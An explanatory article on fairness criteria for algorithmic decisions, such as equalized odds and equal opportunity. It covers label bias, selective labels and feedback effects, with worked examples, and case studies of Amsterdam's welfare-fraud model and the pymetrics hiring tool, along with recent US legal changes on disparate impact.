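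Hedden suggests that the best response to unequal effects may lie outside the algorithm. A congestion charge reduces traffic but takes a larger share of a poor driver's income. A government could cut income tax for low earners rather than abandon the charge or add complicated exemptions. Similarly, it could keep accurate risk scores and address injustice through reparations or criminal justice reform. But a bank or a court cannot make those reforms, which may never happen, and they do not help people who receive unfavourable decisions in the meantime.

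## What if the recorded outcomes are biased, or change in response to decisions?

Equalized odds and equal opportunity compare people who have the same recorded outcome, so both depend on those records being accurate. They also treat outcomes as fixed, although receiving a loan or a prison sentence can change what people do next, and so can expecting one.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

American health systems use commercial algorithms to find patients with complex needs who should get additional help. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used one in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. The algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care, not how ill the patient was, and the health system spends less on Black patients because they have less access to care.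 Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that remedying the disparity would raise the percentage of Black patients receiving additional help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Comparing the algorithm's predictions with recorded costs could easily have missed this problem. According to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a 2025 paper on health care data, the algorithm predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients. Suppose a hospital defines Y = 1 as having high costs and adjusts its thresholds until the true positive rates match. A very sick patient who rarely gets to see a doctor has Y = 0, so equal opportunity doesn't count that patient among those who should get help. The hospital needs a better target, such as the number of active chronic conditions, before it adjusts any thresholds.

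Even an accurate record of the right target can reflect an injustice, as in the earlier example of engineers from poor schools. Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus wrote in a 2020 article that discrimination by employers can make it harder for disabled people to repay a loan, and that equal opportunity does not correct for this.

### Arrests as a record of crime

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, use the term label bias for systematic error in the recorded outcome. Their main example is a court that wants to know who will commit a crime but can see only whom the police arrest. They cite research which found that police in Seattle concentrated their resources in certain areas, and so arrested a larger share of the Black people who delivered drugs than of the white people who did. Another study measured speeding from mobile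 phone movements, and found that the number of tickets varied between neighbourhoods even when drivers sped equally often.

Label bias can hide a gap in true positive rates. Suppose a court released 1,000 defendants from each of two groups, 0 and 1, and later uses their records to test a risk tool. In each group, 600 people commit no further crime and 400 do. Let Y = 1 mean that a person commits no further crime, and Ŷ = 1 that the tool recommends release. Police patrol group 0's neighbourhoods heavily and catch all 400 offenders. In group 1 they catch only 200, so the other 200 are recorded as having committed no further crime.

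| People for whom the tool recommends release | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Among those who commit no crime (true TPR) | 420 of 600 (70%) | 480 of 600 (80%) |
| Among offenders whom police miss | There are none | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Among everyone with a clean record (measured TPR) | 420 of 600 (70%) | 560 of 800 (70%) |

The court measures a rate of 70% in both groups and concludes that the tool satisfies equal opportunity. In fact, a harmless person has a 70% chance of a favourable recommendation in group 0 and an 80% chance in group 1.

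Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, give a general formula for this distortion. If Ỹ is the recorded outcome, then within each group

measured TPR = Pr(Y = 1 ∣ Ỹ = 1) × TPR + Pr(Y = 0 ∣ Ỹ = 1) × FPR.

For group 1 this is 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40% = 70%. The formula holds if, among people in the same group who have the same true outcome, errors in the record are unrelated to the tool's decisions.

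The same errors can make a fair tool look unfair. If the tool recommended release for 80% of harmless people in both groups, the court would measure 80% in group 0 and 70% in group 1. To close this false gap, the court would have to treat group 1 more leniently or group 0 more harshly, even though the police already watch group 0 more closely.

More data may not help when the recorded outcomes are biased. Corbett-Davies and Goel recommended using all the available data, but Zanger-Tishler and colleagues, who include Goel, describe an exception. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed area. If neighbourhoods have little effect on behaviour, the person in the heavily policed area has probably committed fewer crimes, because heavy policing leads to more arrests per crime. But a model trained to predict arrests will rate that person as higher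 risk, because the police are more likely to arrest them again. Adding the neighbourhood to the model therefore makes it better at predicting arrests but worse at predicting crime.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that a developer should leave out a feature if, given the other features, it is correlated with the proxy in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. This version of the result assumes that the model is linear in that feature. The result is hard to apply because nobody observes all crime. For 25,918 felony cases from an American county, the researchers had real data on later arrests but had to simulate later crimes, under various assumptions about how neighbourhood and crime are related. A developer therefore has to make a judgement about local policing that they cannot verify from the data.

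### Outcomes only for the people a lender accepted

A record can also be accurate but incomplete. A lender can find out whether people repay only by lending to them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Suppose 500 people in each group would repay, and past loan officers lent to 400 of them in group 1 but only to the 100 strongest applicants in group 0. The bank now tests a new model.

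| Repayers whom the new model would accept | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Among those who got a loan in the past | 90 of 100 (90%) | 360 of 400 (90%) |
| Among those whom loan officers refused | 160 of 400 (40%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Among all repayers | 250 of 500 (50%) | 400 of 500 (80%) |

The bank can calculate only the top row, where the groups look identical. The more harshly its officers treated group 0 in the past, the more of the new model's mistakes about that group the bank cannot see. It could estimate the missing figures by lending to a random sample of the people it would otherwise refuse, but some of them would default.

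This problem affects much of the evidence about error rates. Jung, Kannan and colleagues (2020) observe in *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior* that research on fairness in machine learning has implicitly studied error rates among people who were inspected, because researchers can compute those rates.

### When equal opportunity corrects biased labels

Biased records can also be a reason to impose equal opportunity. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved that training under this constraint can recover the rule that best predicts the true outcomes, even if the records omit or mislabel many qualified members of a disadvantaged group.

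Suppose an employer has records of 800 people, of whom 200 belong to the disadvantaged group. The most accurate rule would accept half of each group. 80% of the people it accepts are qualified, as are 20% of those it refuses. But biased managers have recorded a random half of the qualified people in the disadvantaged group as unqualified.

| | Other group | Disadvantaged group, in truth | Disadvantaged group, in the record |
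|---|---|---|---|
| Rule accepts: qualified / unqualified | 240 / 60 | 80 / 20 | 40 / 60 |
| Rule refuses: qualified / unqualified | 60 / 240 | 20 / 80 | 10 / 90 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 40% |

An ordinary learning algorithm would refuse everyone in the disadvantaged group. Most of the people the best rule would accept from that group are recorded as unqualified, so refusing them all seems to avoid 20 mistakes. Under equal opportunity, an employer that accepts no qualified people from one group can accept none from the other. Refusing everyone in the larger group would add 180 mistakes, so with this constraint the algorithm keeps the best rule for both groups.

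This works because the best rule still has equal true positive rates in the biased record. The managers' errors fall at random on qualified people, so the 50 still labelled "qualified" are a representative sample of the 100 who deserve the label. In the court example, the record instead included offenders in the favourable category, which distorted the measured rate.

The theorem also covers data from which some people are missing. Let r be the disadvantaged group's share of the population before anyone goes missing, and η the best rule's error rate. In the disadvantaged group, a share β₁ of qualified people and β₀ of unqualified people remain in the data, and the record mislabels a share ν of the qualified people who remain. Training under equal opportunity recovers the best rule if

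(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν)β₁ − ηβ₀] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₀ − η(1 − 2ν)β₁] > 0.

Under the top condition, the best rule appears to make fewer mistakes than refusing everyone would, and under the bottom condition, fewer than accepting everyone would. In the example, the two expressions equal 0.40 and 0.65. If the disadvantaged group is at most a quarter of the population and η is below a third, both conditions hold however severe the bias, as long as some qualified people in that group are still recorded as qualified. But if the group made up 80% of the population in the example, the top expression would be −0.04, and the algorithm would refuse everyone in both groups.

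Equalized odds works less well here. It excludes the best rule, which has false positive rates of 20% and 40% in the record because it accepts qualified people whom the managers mislabelled. If qualified people are missing from the data rather than mislabelled, equalized odds succeeds under the same condition as equal opportunity.

Demographic parity can fail in that case too. Blum and Stangl give the example of a perfect rule that accepts half of each group. If half of the qualified people in the disadvantaged group are missing from the data, the rule accepts only a third of those who remain, so it violates demographic parity. Another approach gives more weight to the group's remaining qualified people until their share matches the other group's. This corrects for missing qualified people or for mislabelling, but can fail when both occur. If enough unqualified people are also missing, the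 share of people labelled qualified may look right even though half of the qualified people have the wrong label.

The theorem's main assumption is that the groups have equal base rates and the best rule is equally accurate for both. The best rule therefore satisfies equal opportunity on the true outcomes, and the constraint makes the algorithm recover it. Blum and Stangl defend the assumption by pointing to crimes that different groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates. Sharma and Deshpande prove that the two conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. They also extend the result to any data and any family of classifiers, provided that the most accurate classifier in the family is fair and robust.

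These extensions still assume that the most accurate rule is fair. In the earlier infra-marginality example, the lender's most accurate rule violated equal opportunity, so the constraint would have excluded it even with perfect records. The extensions also assume that labelling errors are random. If the managers mainly marked down qualified people who had taken career breaks, the qualified people they didn't mark down would no longer be a representative sample. An employer can't check either assumption from the biased record alone, so it needs outside evidence about how the record was made.

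### How a loan changes a borrower's score

Even with perfect records, a criterion can harm the people it is supposed to protect. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, a paper that Hardt co-wrote, study what lending does to a group's average credit score. In their simulation, a borrower who repays gains 75 points and one who defaults loses 150. If a borrower repays with probability ρ, the expected change is

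75ρ − 150(1 − ρ),

which is positive only if ρ is above two-thirds. People whom the bank refuses keep the same score on average. The model covers one round of lending.

Consider 100 people in a disadvantaged group, of whom 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 30 have a 70% chance and 50 have a 40% chance. A loan would change their scores by an expected 52.5, 7.5 and −60 points, respectively. As the bank lends to more of the group, starting with the safest borrowers, the group's average score changes as follows.

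| Share of the group that gets a loan | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| 20% | +10.5 |
| 50% | +12.75 |
| 60% | +6.75 |
| 71% | about 0 |
| 100% | −17.25 |

Liu and colleagues call this relationship the outcome curve. Suppose a default costs the bank four times what it earns on a repaid loan. The bank then lends only to people with a repayment chance above 80%, who make up 20% of the group, and the group's average score rises by 10.5 points. Liu and colleagues say that a criterion causes "relative harm" if the group does worse than it would under profit maximization, and "active harm" if its average score falls. A bank that maximizes profit never causes active harm if it requires a higher chance of repayment than borrowers need to gain from a loan on average, as this bank does.

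Suppose the other group is so much larger that the bank keeps its most profitable policy there, lending to 60% of that group and to 67.5% of its repayers. Demographic parity requires the bank to lend to 60% of the disadvantaged group too, and the average gain falls to 6.75 points, which is relative harm. If the bank instead follows equal opportunity, it must lend to 67.5% of the disadvantaged group's repayers, which means lending to about 52% of the group. The average gain is then about 11.5 points, slightly more than under profit maximization. If the bank lent to more than 71% of the larger group, demographic parity would cause active harm.

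Liu and colleagues prove that demographic parity and equal opportunity can each raise, lower or leave unchanged a group's average score, and that in some settings demographic parity helps while equal opportunity harms. They also identify a common-sense case for equal opportunity. It can avoid active harm where demographic parity causes it if the two groups' score distributions are the same except that one is shifted downwards, and the chance of repayment rises linearly with the score. This result also requires the mild condition that lending to everyone above the disadvantaged group's average score would raise that average.

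Equal opportunity can also cause relative harm by reducing lending to the disadvantaged group. Suppose 40 of its 100 members have a 95% chance of repaying and the other 60 have a 5% chance. A bank that lends to the 40 reaches 93% of the group's repayers, but only 67.5% of repayers in the larger group. To equalize these rates without changing its policy for the larger group, the bank would have to refuse about 11 of those 40 applicants. This happens when chances of repaying vary so widely within the disadvantaged group that it has a lower selection rate but a higher true positive rate. Demographic parity never has this effect on a group with the lower selection rate.

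The simulation used the credit scores from the 2016 study, but only for Black and white people. When a default cost the bank four times what it earned on a good loan, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black people. Equal opportunity and profit maximization raised it by similar amounts. When a default cost ten times as much, no criterion caused active harm. The bank was then so cautious that fairness criteria could push its lending closer to the level that was best for borrowers.

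These results depend heavily on the assumed penalty for default. If a default lowered a borrower's score by 75 points instead of 150, the average score of the group of 100 in the first example would rise even if the bank lent to everyone. The results also depend on how accurately the score measures ability to repay. When it underestimates a group's ability, the bank lends too little to that group, and Liu and colleagues show that fairness criteria then help in a wider range of cases.

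They suggest directly raising the group's average score as far as possible within a limit on the bank's lost profit. In the example, a bank that could afford the loss would lend to the 50 people whose scores are expected to rise. This avoids loans that are likely to hurt borrowers, but it requires a reliable estimate of how a loan affects them.

### Rules that affect whether people break the law

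In the model of Liu and colleagues, people respond only after the decision. Jung and colleagues suppose instead that people know the rule and take it into account when deciding whether to commit a crime. A court sees evidence of varying strength and convicts people when it is strong enough. Here a positive decision is a conviction, so TPR is the share of guilty people whom the court convicts and FPR is the share of innocent people. Committing a crime raises a person's chance of conviction by TPR − FPR, and the person commits it if

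(gain from the crime − gain from staying honest) / penalty ≥ TPR − FPR.

Groups may differ in these gains and penalties, for example because one has better access to legal jobs. But to minimize crime, the court should still make TPR − FPR as large as possible in every group. If guilt produces the same kind of evidence in each group, the court can do this by using the same standard of evidence for all of them, so the rule that minimizes crime satisfies equalized odds.

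Suppose a tax authority fines people based on evidence of cheating. Among cheats, 50% leave strong evidence, 25% leave moderate evidence and 25% leave weak evidence. Among honest people, the shares are 5%, 30% and 65%. If the authority fines only people with strong evidence, cheating raises the chance of a fine by 45 percentage points (50 − 5). If it also fines people with moderate evidence, cheating raises the chance by only 40 points (75 − 35), because moderate evidence is more common among honest people than among cheats.

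Now suppose 60% of group 0 and 20% of group 1 cheat, and the authority fines anyone who is more likely than not to have cheated. Given moderate evidence, the chance of guilt is 56% in group 0 and 17% in group 1, so the authority fines people on moderate evidence only in group 0. It therefore fines 35% of honest people in group 0, compared with 5% in group 1, because it counts people's group against them regardless of their own honesty. It also deters cheating in group 0 less than it would if it required strong evidence.

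Corbett-Davies and Goel's argument for a single risk threshold treats behaviour as fixed. In a direct reply, Jung and colleagues conclude that the choice between a single risk threshold and equal error rates depends on whether people respond to the rule. However, the court in their model aims only to reduce crime and gives no separate weight to the harm of convicting innocent people.

They extend the result to a court that sees only the people whom police inspect. The police want as many successful inspections as possible and may inspect one group more often. The rule that minimizes crime still equalizes error rates among inspected people, as long as police inspect some people in every group. But innocent people in different groups can still face different risks of conviction. If police inspect 40% of one group and 10% of another, and the court convicts 5% of the innocent people they inspect,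 then 2% of all innocent people in the first group are convicted, compared with 0.5% in the second.

The result can also fail when evidence is more reliable for one group. If the court had perfect evidence about group 1 and poor evidence about group 0, the rule that minimizes crime would make no mistakes about group 1 and some about group 0. Equalized odds would require the court to make mistakes about group 1 as well, which would weaken deterrence there. The argument for equalized odds is therefore unreliable where meeting the criterion reduces accuracy most.

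### Changing what a decision is worth

Equalized odds and predictive parity conflict only when base rates differ between groups, and base rates can change if people respond to decisions by changing their behaviour. Penn and Patty (2026) show in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* that a decision maker can satisfy both criteria by also choosing the stakes, meaning how much a favourable decision is worth to the person who receives it.

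In their model, Y = 1 means that a person complies with a requirement. Complying has a private cost c, which is negative for people who would rather comply anyway. If the stakes for group a are s_a, a member complies when

c ≤ s_a × (TPR − FPR).

The decision maker first equalizes the true and false positive rates across groups by randomizing some decisions, much as Hardt and colleagues do. It then adjusts the stakes until both groups comply at the same rate. Because the groups then have equal base rates as well as equal error rates, favourable decisions are equally reliable in both.

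Suppose the true positive rate is 70% and the false positive rate is 30% in both groups. Costs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of $100 and a mean of $0 in group 1 and $100 in group 0.

| | Value of a favourable decision | Share who comply | Compliers among people with a favourable decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | $100 | 66% | 82% |
| Group 0, same stakes | $100 | 27% | 47% |
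| Group 0, higher stakes | $350 | 66% | 82% |

The decision maker meets both criteria, but the same decision is now worth $350 to one person and $100 to another because they belong to different groups. Penn and Patty prove that unequal stakes are unavoidable when compliance is more expensive throughout one group's distribution, as it is here.

When neither group's costs are higher throughout, equal stakes can equalize compliance. In one of their examples, costs average 0 in one group and 1 in the other, but vary twice as much in the group with the lower average. With the right equal stakes, 84% of each group complies. In another example, the group whose costs vary less has an average cost of −1. Equal stakes can then equalize compliance only if they are negative, which makes a favourable decision a burden. Compliance falls from 50% in one group and 84% in the other to 16% in both. This meets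 both statistical criteria by discouraging the behaviour that the decision maker wants.

Penn and Patty present their method as a proof that the criteria can be compatible, not as a policy recommendation. They compare unequal stakes to means-tested benefits and fines that rise with income, but those policies depend on a person's own finances. The stakes in the model depend on group membership, so even a rich member of group 0 would get the larger reward. The decision maker would also need to know how costs vary within each group. The method requires that people can still choose their behaviour when they learn the rule, so it cannot help with a medical diagnosis or a past conviction.

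## Where are the criteria used, and does the law allow them?

Free software lets anyone with a trained model impose equalized odds or equal opportunity on it, but two of the best-documented live systems used other tests. Amsterdam tried to equalize a different measure of error in a model that checked welfare applications, and the vendor of a hiring tool compared selection rates. The law helps explain the vendor's choice, because American rules on unintended discrimination in hiring use selection rates, and setting a separate threshold for each racial group may be illegal.

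### Software that enforces the criteria

ThresholdOptimizer, the tool that Narla tested, follows the 2016 procedure. According to the Fairlearn documentation, it can equalize true positive rates, false positive rates, both, or selection rates. The default is demographic parity, the criterion that Hardt and colleagues argued against. Before version 0.10, the tool used a classifier's yes-or-no predictions by default instead of its scores, which leaves far fewer ways to adjust a decision. Newer versions can tolerate small gaps between groups under every criterion except equalized odds, although Cruz and Hardt showed that a small tolerance under equalized odds can remove the need for lotteries.

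An example in the Fairlearn user guide shows how much randomness exact equality can require. The developers apply equalized odds by race to predictions of which diabetes patients will return to hospital. The score is most accurate for Asian patients, so the tool has to discard more of the information about them. It ignores the scores of a random 44.5% of Asian patients and predicts a return to hospital for a random 51.1% of those people. An Asian patient with the lowest possible score therefore has a 23% chance (0.445 × 0.511) of being predicted to return. For a white patient with the same score, the chance is less than 4%. The developers warn that this is levelling down, and that a rule giving everyone in a group a minimum chance of a positive prediction is unacceptable in some uses.

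The Alan Turing Institute's guide *Equalised Odds Post-Processing* lists IBM's software package AIF360 as another resource. The method requires an organisation to use people's group membership when it makes decisions, and the guide cautions that the law may not allow this.

### Amsterdam's welfare applications

Public bodies often do not measure error rates by group. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Rotterdam had never tested whether its welfare fraud model flagged vulnerable groups too often, and the French social security agency had never audited its model for bias. Amsterdam took much more care. Its model, Smart Check, used 15 features, none of them gender or ethnicity, to predict which welfare applications deserved investigation. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could demand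 bank statements or visit the applicant's home.

As with COMPAS, a positive prediction is unfavourable here. The table shows how the first version of the model treated applicants with and without Dutch nationality. The true positive rates follow from the other figures, which come from Lighthouse Reports.

| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Flagged, among those who did not need investigating (FPR) | 43.9% | 25.9% |
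| Flagged, among those who did (TPR) | 59% | 44% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, among the whole group | 17.7% | 13.7% |

The model violated equalized odds because it flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch applicants, both among those who needed investigating and among those who did not. But its flags were slightly more likely to be correct for non-Dutch applicants.

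The city chose to equalize the last row, which it called the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This is not the false positive rate. The two are related by

false positive share = (1 − base rate) × FPR.

The figures in the table imply that about 60% of non-Dutch applicants and 47% of Dutch ones needed investigating. If the city had reduced the non-Dutch false positive share to 13.7%, the false positive rate for that group would still have been about 34%. Among applicants who did not need investigating, non-Dutch ones would still have been 1.3 times as likely as Dutch ones to be flagged. This is because the city's measure is the share of the whole group that is wrongly flagged, whereas equalized odds compares the risk of being flagged among only those who did not need investigating.

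To correct the model, the city retrained it on reweighted past cases. It gave more weight to Western applicants who had needed investigating and non-Western applicants who had not, and less to the rest. In tests, this almost removed the gap in false positive shares between Western and non-Western applicants. But flags became less equal in reliability, and the gap between full-time parents' false positive rate and the lower rate of other people widened.

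The journalists call such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed. This is a little too strong, because better predictions can narrow several gaps at once.

The city then used the corrected model on all new applications from June to August 2023, and the bias reversed. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations than before, and these were hardly more likely to find a problem. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low, because more than half of the training cases deserved investigation, whereas the city's caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of applicants. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of investigations, but nobody has explained why the bias changed direction. In November 2023 the city announced it was shelving the pilot.

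The city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register had listed its bias analysis among the advantages of the pilot. The analysis was useful, but its results did not carry over to the next set of applicants. Part of the problem may have been the labels, which came from past investigations. The city admitted that deciding who was "investigation-worthy" was partly subjective, so a gap in error rates could reflect the judgement of earlier caseworkers as well as the model's mistakes.

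This case also shows a practical strength of the 2016 criteria: outsiders can check them without seeing individual records. European data protection law stopped the city from sharing those records, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them only the number of correct and incorrect predictions in each group. These totals are enough to check equalized odds. A causal test or a search for similar individuals would have needed much more information.

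No such test could answer a more basic objection to the project. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the city consulted a council of welfare recipients, who sharply criticised the project. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, argue that a statistically balanced system can still serve a punitive welfare policy, and that the people it affects should be able to influence its purpose before deployment.

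### A hiring tool that passed in aggregate

The largest study of a hiring tool in live use, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), had to rely on selection rates. The Stanford-led study obtained records of about 4.2 million applications from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games. Between 2018 and 2022, 3.4 million people submitted these applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in its database. It then recommended applicants who scored above 0.5.

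pymetrics says that it tries to remove bias from every model. Outside researchers whom it funded examined seven models and found that the company had constrained their training to avoid adverse impact, meaning a breach of the four-fifths rule. Overall, the tool recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest rate is 90% of the highest, so the tool passes.

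Bommasani and colleagues got a different result when they examined each position separately, as federal guidelines require for a single employer. They counted a gap as adverse impact only if it was also statistically significant.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group who applied to at least one of them | 30.7% | 18.5% |
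| Share of the group's applications that went to them | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra applications recommended if rates at those positions had been equal | 11,513 | 29,320 |

(A summary on the university's website, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, gives 26% and 15% as shares of applicants, but they are shares of applications.)

Pooling hid the gaps because they favored different groups in different positions. Suppose a tool recommends 80% of Black applicants and 40% of white applicants for warehouse jobs, and the reverse for office jobs. If each group's applicants are split evenly between the two kinds of job, both groups have an overall rate of 60%, although one group's rate is half the other's for each kind of job. Gaps in true positive rates can cancel out in the same way, so an auditor who checks equal opportunity should also check each position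 separately.

These figures may overstate or understate the problem. About 60% of applicants did not report their race, and the analysis left out positions with fewer than 30 people who did. Bommasani and colleagues think they probably undercounted adverse impact. They also corrected for the number of positions they tested, since some gaps will look significant by chance. Without this correction, the share of positions with adverse impact on Black applicants is 17.6% instead of 10.6%. Stanford University (2026) reports that the researchers do not yet know why the tools are biased.

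### What an error-rate test could have caught

Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how well the applicants would have done the job, so they could not calculate true or false positive rates. A lower selection rate for Black applicants at one bank might mean that the tool overlooked good candidates, or that a smaller share of the Black applicants suited that job.

The company could have used its training data to check whether each model recognised Black and white employees equally often, but this test would have been weak. If 5 of an employer's 50 example employees are Black, the true positive rate for that group can only be 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%. The false positive rate would mean even less, because the random people in the database were not known to be bad at the job. And if the employer had discriminated in the past, its current staff would be a poor standard of merit.

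A better test would also cover the people the tool rejects. But a lender sees repayments only from its own borrowers, and an employer has the same problem. It would have to accept a random sample of rejected applicants, which few employers are likely to do willingly.

The study's other main finding can't be detected from the error rates of individual models. Of the people who applied for ten positions through pymetrics, 4% were not recommended for any of them, an outcome Bommasani and colleagues call systemic rejection. If rejections had been independent across positions, each with the average rejection rate of 41.8%, fewer than 2 people in 10,000 would have been rejected for all ten.

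Equalized odds does not prevent the same qualified people from being rejected everywhere. Suppose ten employers each accept 60% of qualified people in every group. If their decisions are independent, about one qualified person in 10,000 is rejected by all ten, but if they all use the same model, 40% are. Each employer has the same error rates in both cases.

Bommasani and colleagues also asked pymetrics to score about 940 applicants with 495 of its models. Every applicant would have received a recommendation from at least 52 models, so nobody was unsuitable for every job. But people apply for only some jobs, and when the researchers simulated applications to a plausible range of positions, an applicant had to apply for 25 to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

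### Tests that create equally qualified applicants

An auditor can sometimes do without outcome data when a tool reads text. Economists have long tested employers by sending them invented applications. In the largest such study, which Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed, Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent 83,000 applications to 108 large American firms. They made the applications equally appealing apart from traits such as the race a name suggests. There was discrimination against distinctively Black names in about 7% of positions. Because the applicants are equally qualified by design, a gap in callbacks is close to the gap that equal opportunity forbids.

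The same approach suits a language model that screens CVs, since an auditor can submit one CV under many names. The auditor can also vary dialect. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Valentin Hofmann and others, which found that AI makes covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect.

However, these tests would not detect a language model that ignores names but undervalues the kind of experience more common in one group, because both versions of the CV contain the same experience. To detect this fault, an employer would have to compare the groups' true positive rates, using real people whose later performance it knows. Auditors also cannot use these tests on the pymetrics games, which contain no name or text to change.

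### Two American rules that pull in different directions

Besides the doctrine of disparate impact, American law has a rule against disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of their group. The 2016 adjustment procedure is hard to reconcile with either.

Separate thresholds are hard to defend against a claim of disparate treatment. Two applicants with the same score can receive different decisions solely because of their race, and Fairlearn's developers warn users about this risk. For hiring, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 specifically forbids employers to adjust employment test scores, or to use different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A court might have to decide whether a model's output counts as such a test, but the wording closely describes both Cole's 1972 method and its 2016 successor. Lenders face a similar problem,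 because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act also forbids discrimination by race and sex.

Disparate impact raises a different problem, because the usual first test compares selection rates. In an earlier example, a lender satisfied equalized odds with selection rates of 50% and 38%, a ratio of 0.76. An employer with the same rates would fail the four-fifths rule, which requires a ratio of at least 0.8. The employer could argue that its decisions reflect a business need, but it would still have to make that argument even though its error rates were equal.

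An employer can reduce the risk of disparate treatment by using group data only to train or choose a model, so that the finished model treats identical applicants alike. The employer can also measure error rates without changing any decisions. Both approaches are easier to defend in court than setting a separate threshold for each race, though neither guarantees that the employer will win.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

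Since 2025 the federal government has been abandoning disparate impact. President Trump's Executive Order 14281 of April 23, 2025 directed agencies to remove it from their guidance, regulations and enforcement, as NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* explains. The order, titled "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy", uses "equality of opportunity" in a sense close to careers open to talents, not in the paper's sense of equal true positive rates.

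In lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a final rule on April 22, 2026, effective July 21. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the rule removes the "effects test", the regulation's basis for disparate impact claims since 1977. It also adds prohibitions and conditions for special-purpose credit programmes, through which lenders offer credit to people in disadvantaged groups. These programmes had been one of the few ways an American lender could openly consider group membership.

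Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading of the law. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* expects lawsuits from states and campaign groups, and notes that California, Massachusetts and New Jersey have strict rules. So a national bank still has reason to monitor its selection rates.

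The Justice Department concluded in a June 9, 2026 opinion that federal guidelines on disparate impact in employment are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to discriminate by race. Under the opinion, an employer can justify a hiring test by showing that it is reasonable, is useful or serves a valid business purpose. A challenger must show that the test caused the unequal results and identify an alternative that works equally well for the employer and produces less unequal results.

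This last requirement could make outcome data more important. To show that another model works equally well, a challenger would need to know how the people that model selects perform on the job. The same data would also give true positive rates among the people whose performance is known.

The opinion does not change the Civil Rights Act, and workers can still bring disparate impact claims themselves (Zheliabovskii, *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, 2026). But employers now have conflicting advice. The opinion may complicate their decisions about whether to keep testing for unintended bias (Bloomberg Government, *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests*, 2026).

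The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law on job discrimination, also plans to withdraw its interpretation of the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. Its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Other agencies could keep applying the guidelines.

In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed ending the reports in which larger employers disclose the race and sex of their staff. These reports cannot be used to calculate error rates, or even selection rates, because they omit rejected applicants. But without them, the agency would find it harder to identify employers to investigate.

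None of these changes makes group-specific thresholds easier to defend, because the government is keeping the rule against unequal treatment, which is the main obstacle to the 2016 procedure. The rule it is weakening is the one against unequal results.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City requires employers to test hiring algorithms for bias, but not for unequal error rates. Under Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, an employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the city department that enforces the law, says the audit must at least compare selection or scoring rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but the auditor does not have to find out who was qualified. The scoring rate is the share of a group who score above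 the median.

Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish the results but not to act on them. An employer whose tool selects one group half as often as another can keep using the tool, unless doing so breaks a separate discrimination law.

The guidance also permits the kind of pooling that hid the gaps in the pymetrics data. An auditor may combine records from several employers, even if they used the tool for different types of job. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that regulators require results for each position instead. Reporting by position could leave too few people in some groups for a reliable test, and the city does not allow auditors to guess people's race when that data is missing.

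Compliance is another weakness. Bommasani and colleagues cite research showing that employers have considerable freedom to decide that the law does not cover them. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the state comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", partly because officials mishandled complaints and made mistakes when checking compliance.

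The city also takes its race and sex categories from the federal government. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) uses the categories in one of the reports that the EEOC now proposes to abolish. If the EEOC abolishes that report, the city may have to write the categories into its own rules.

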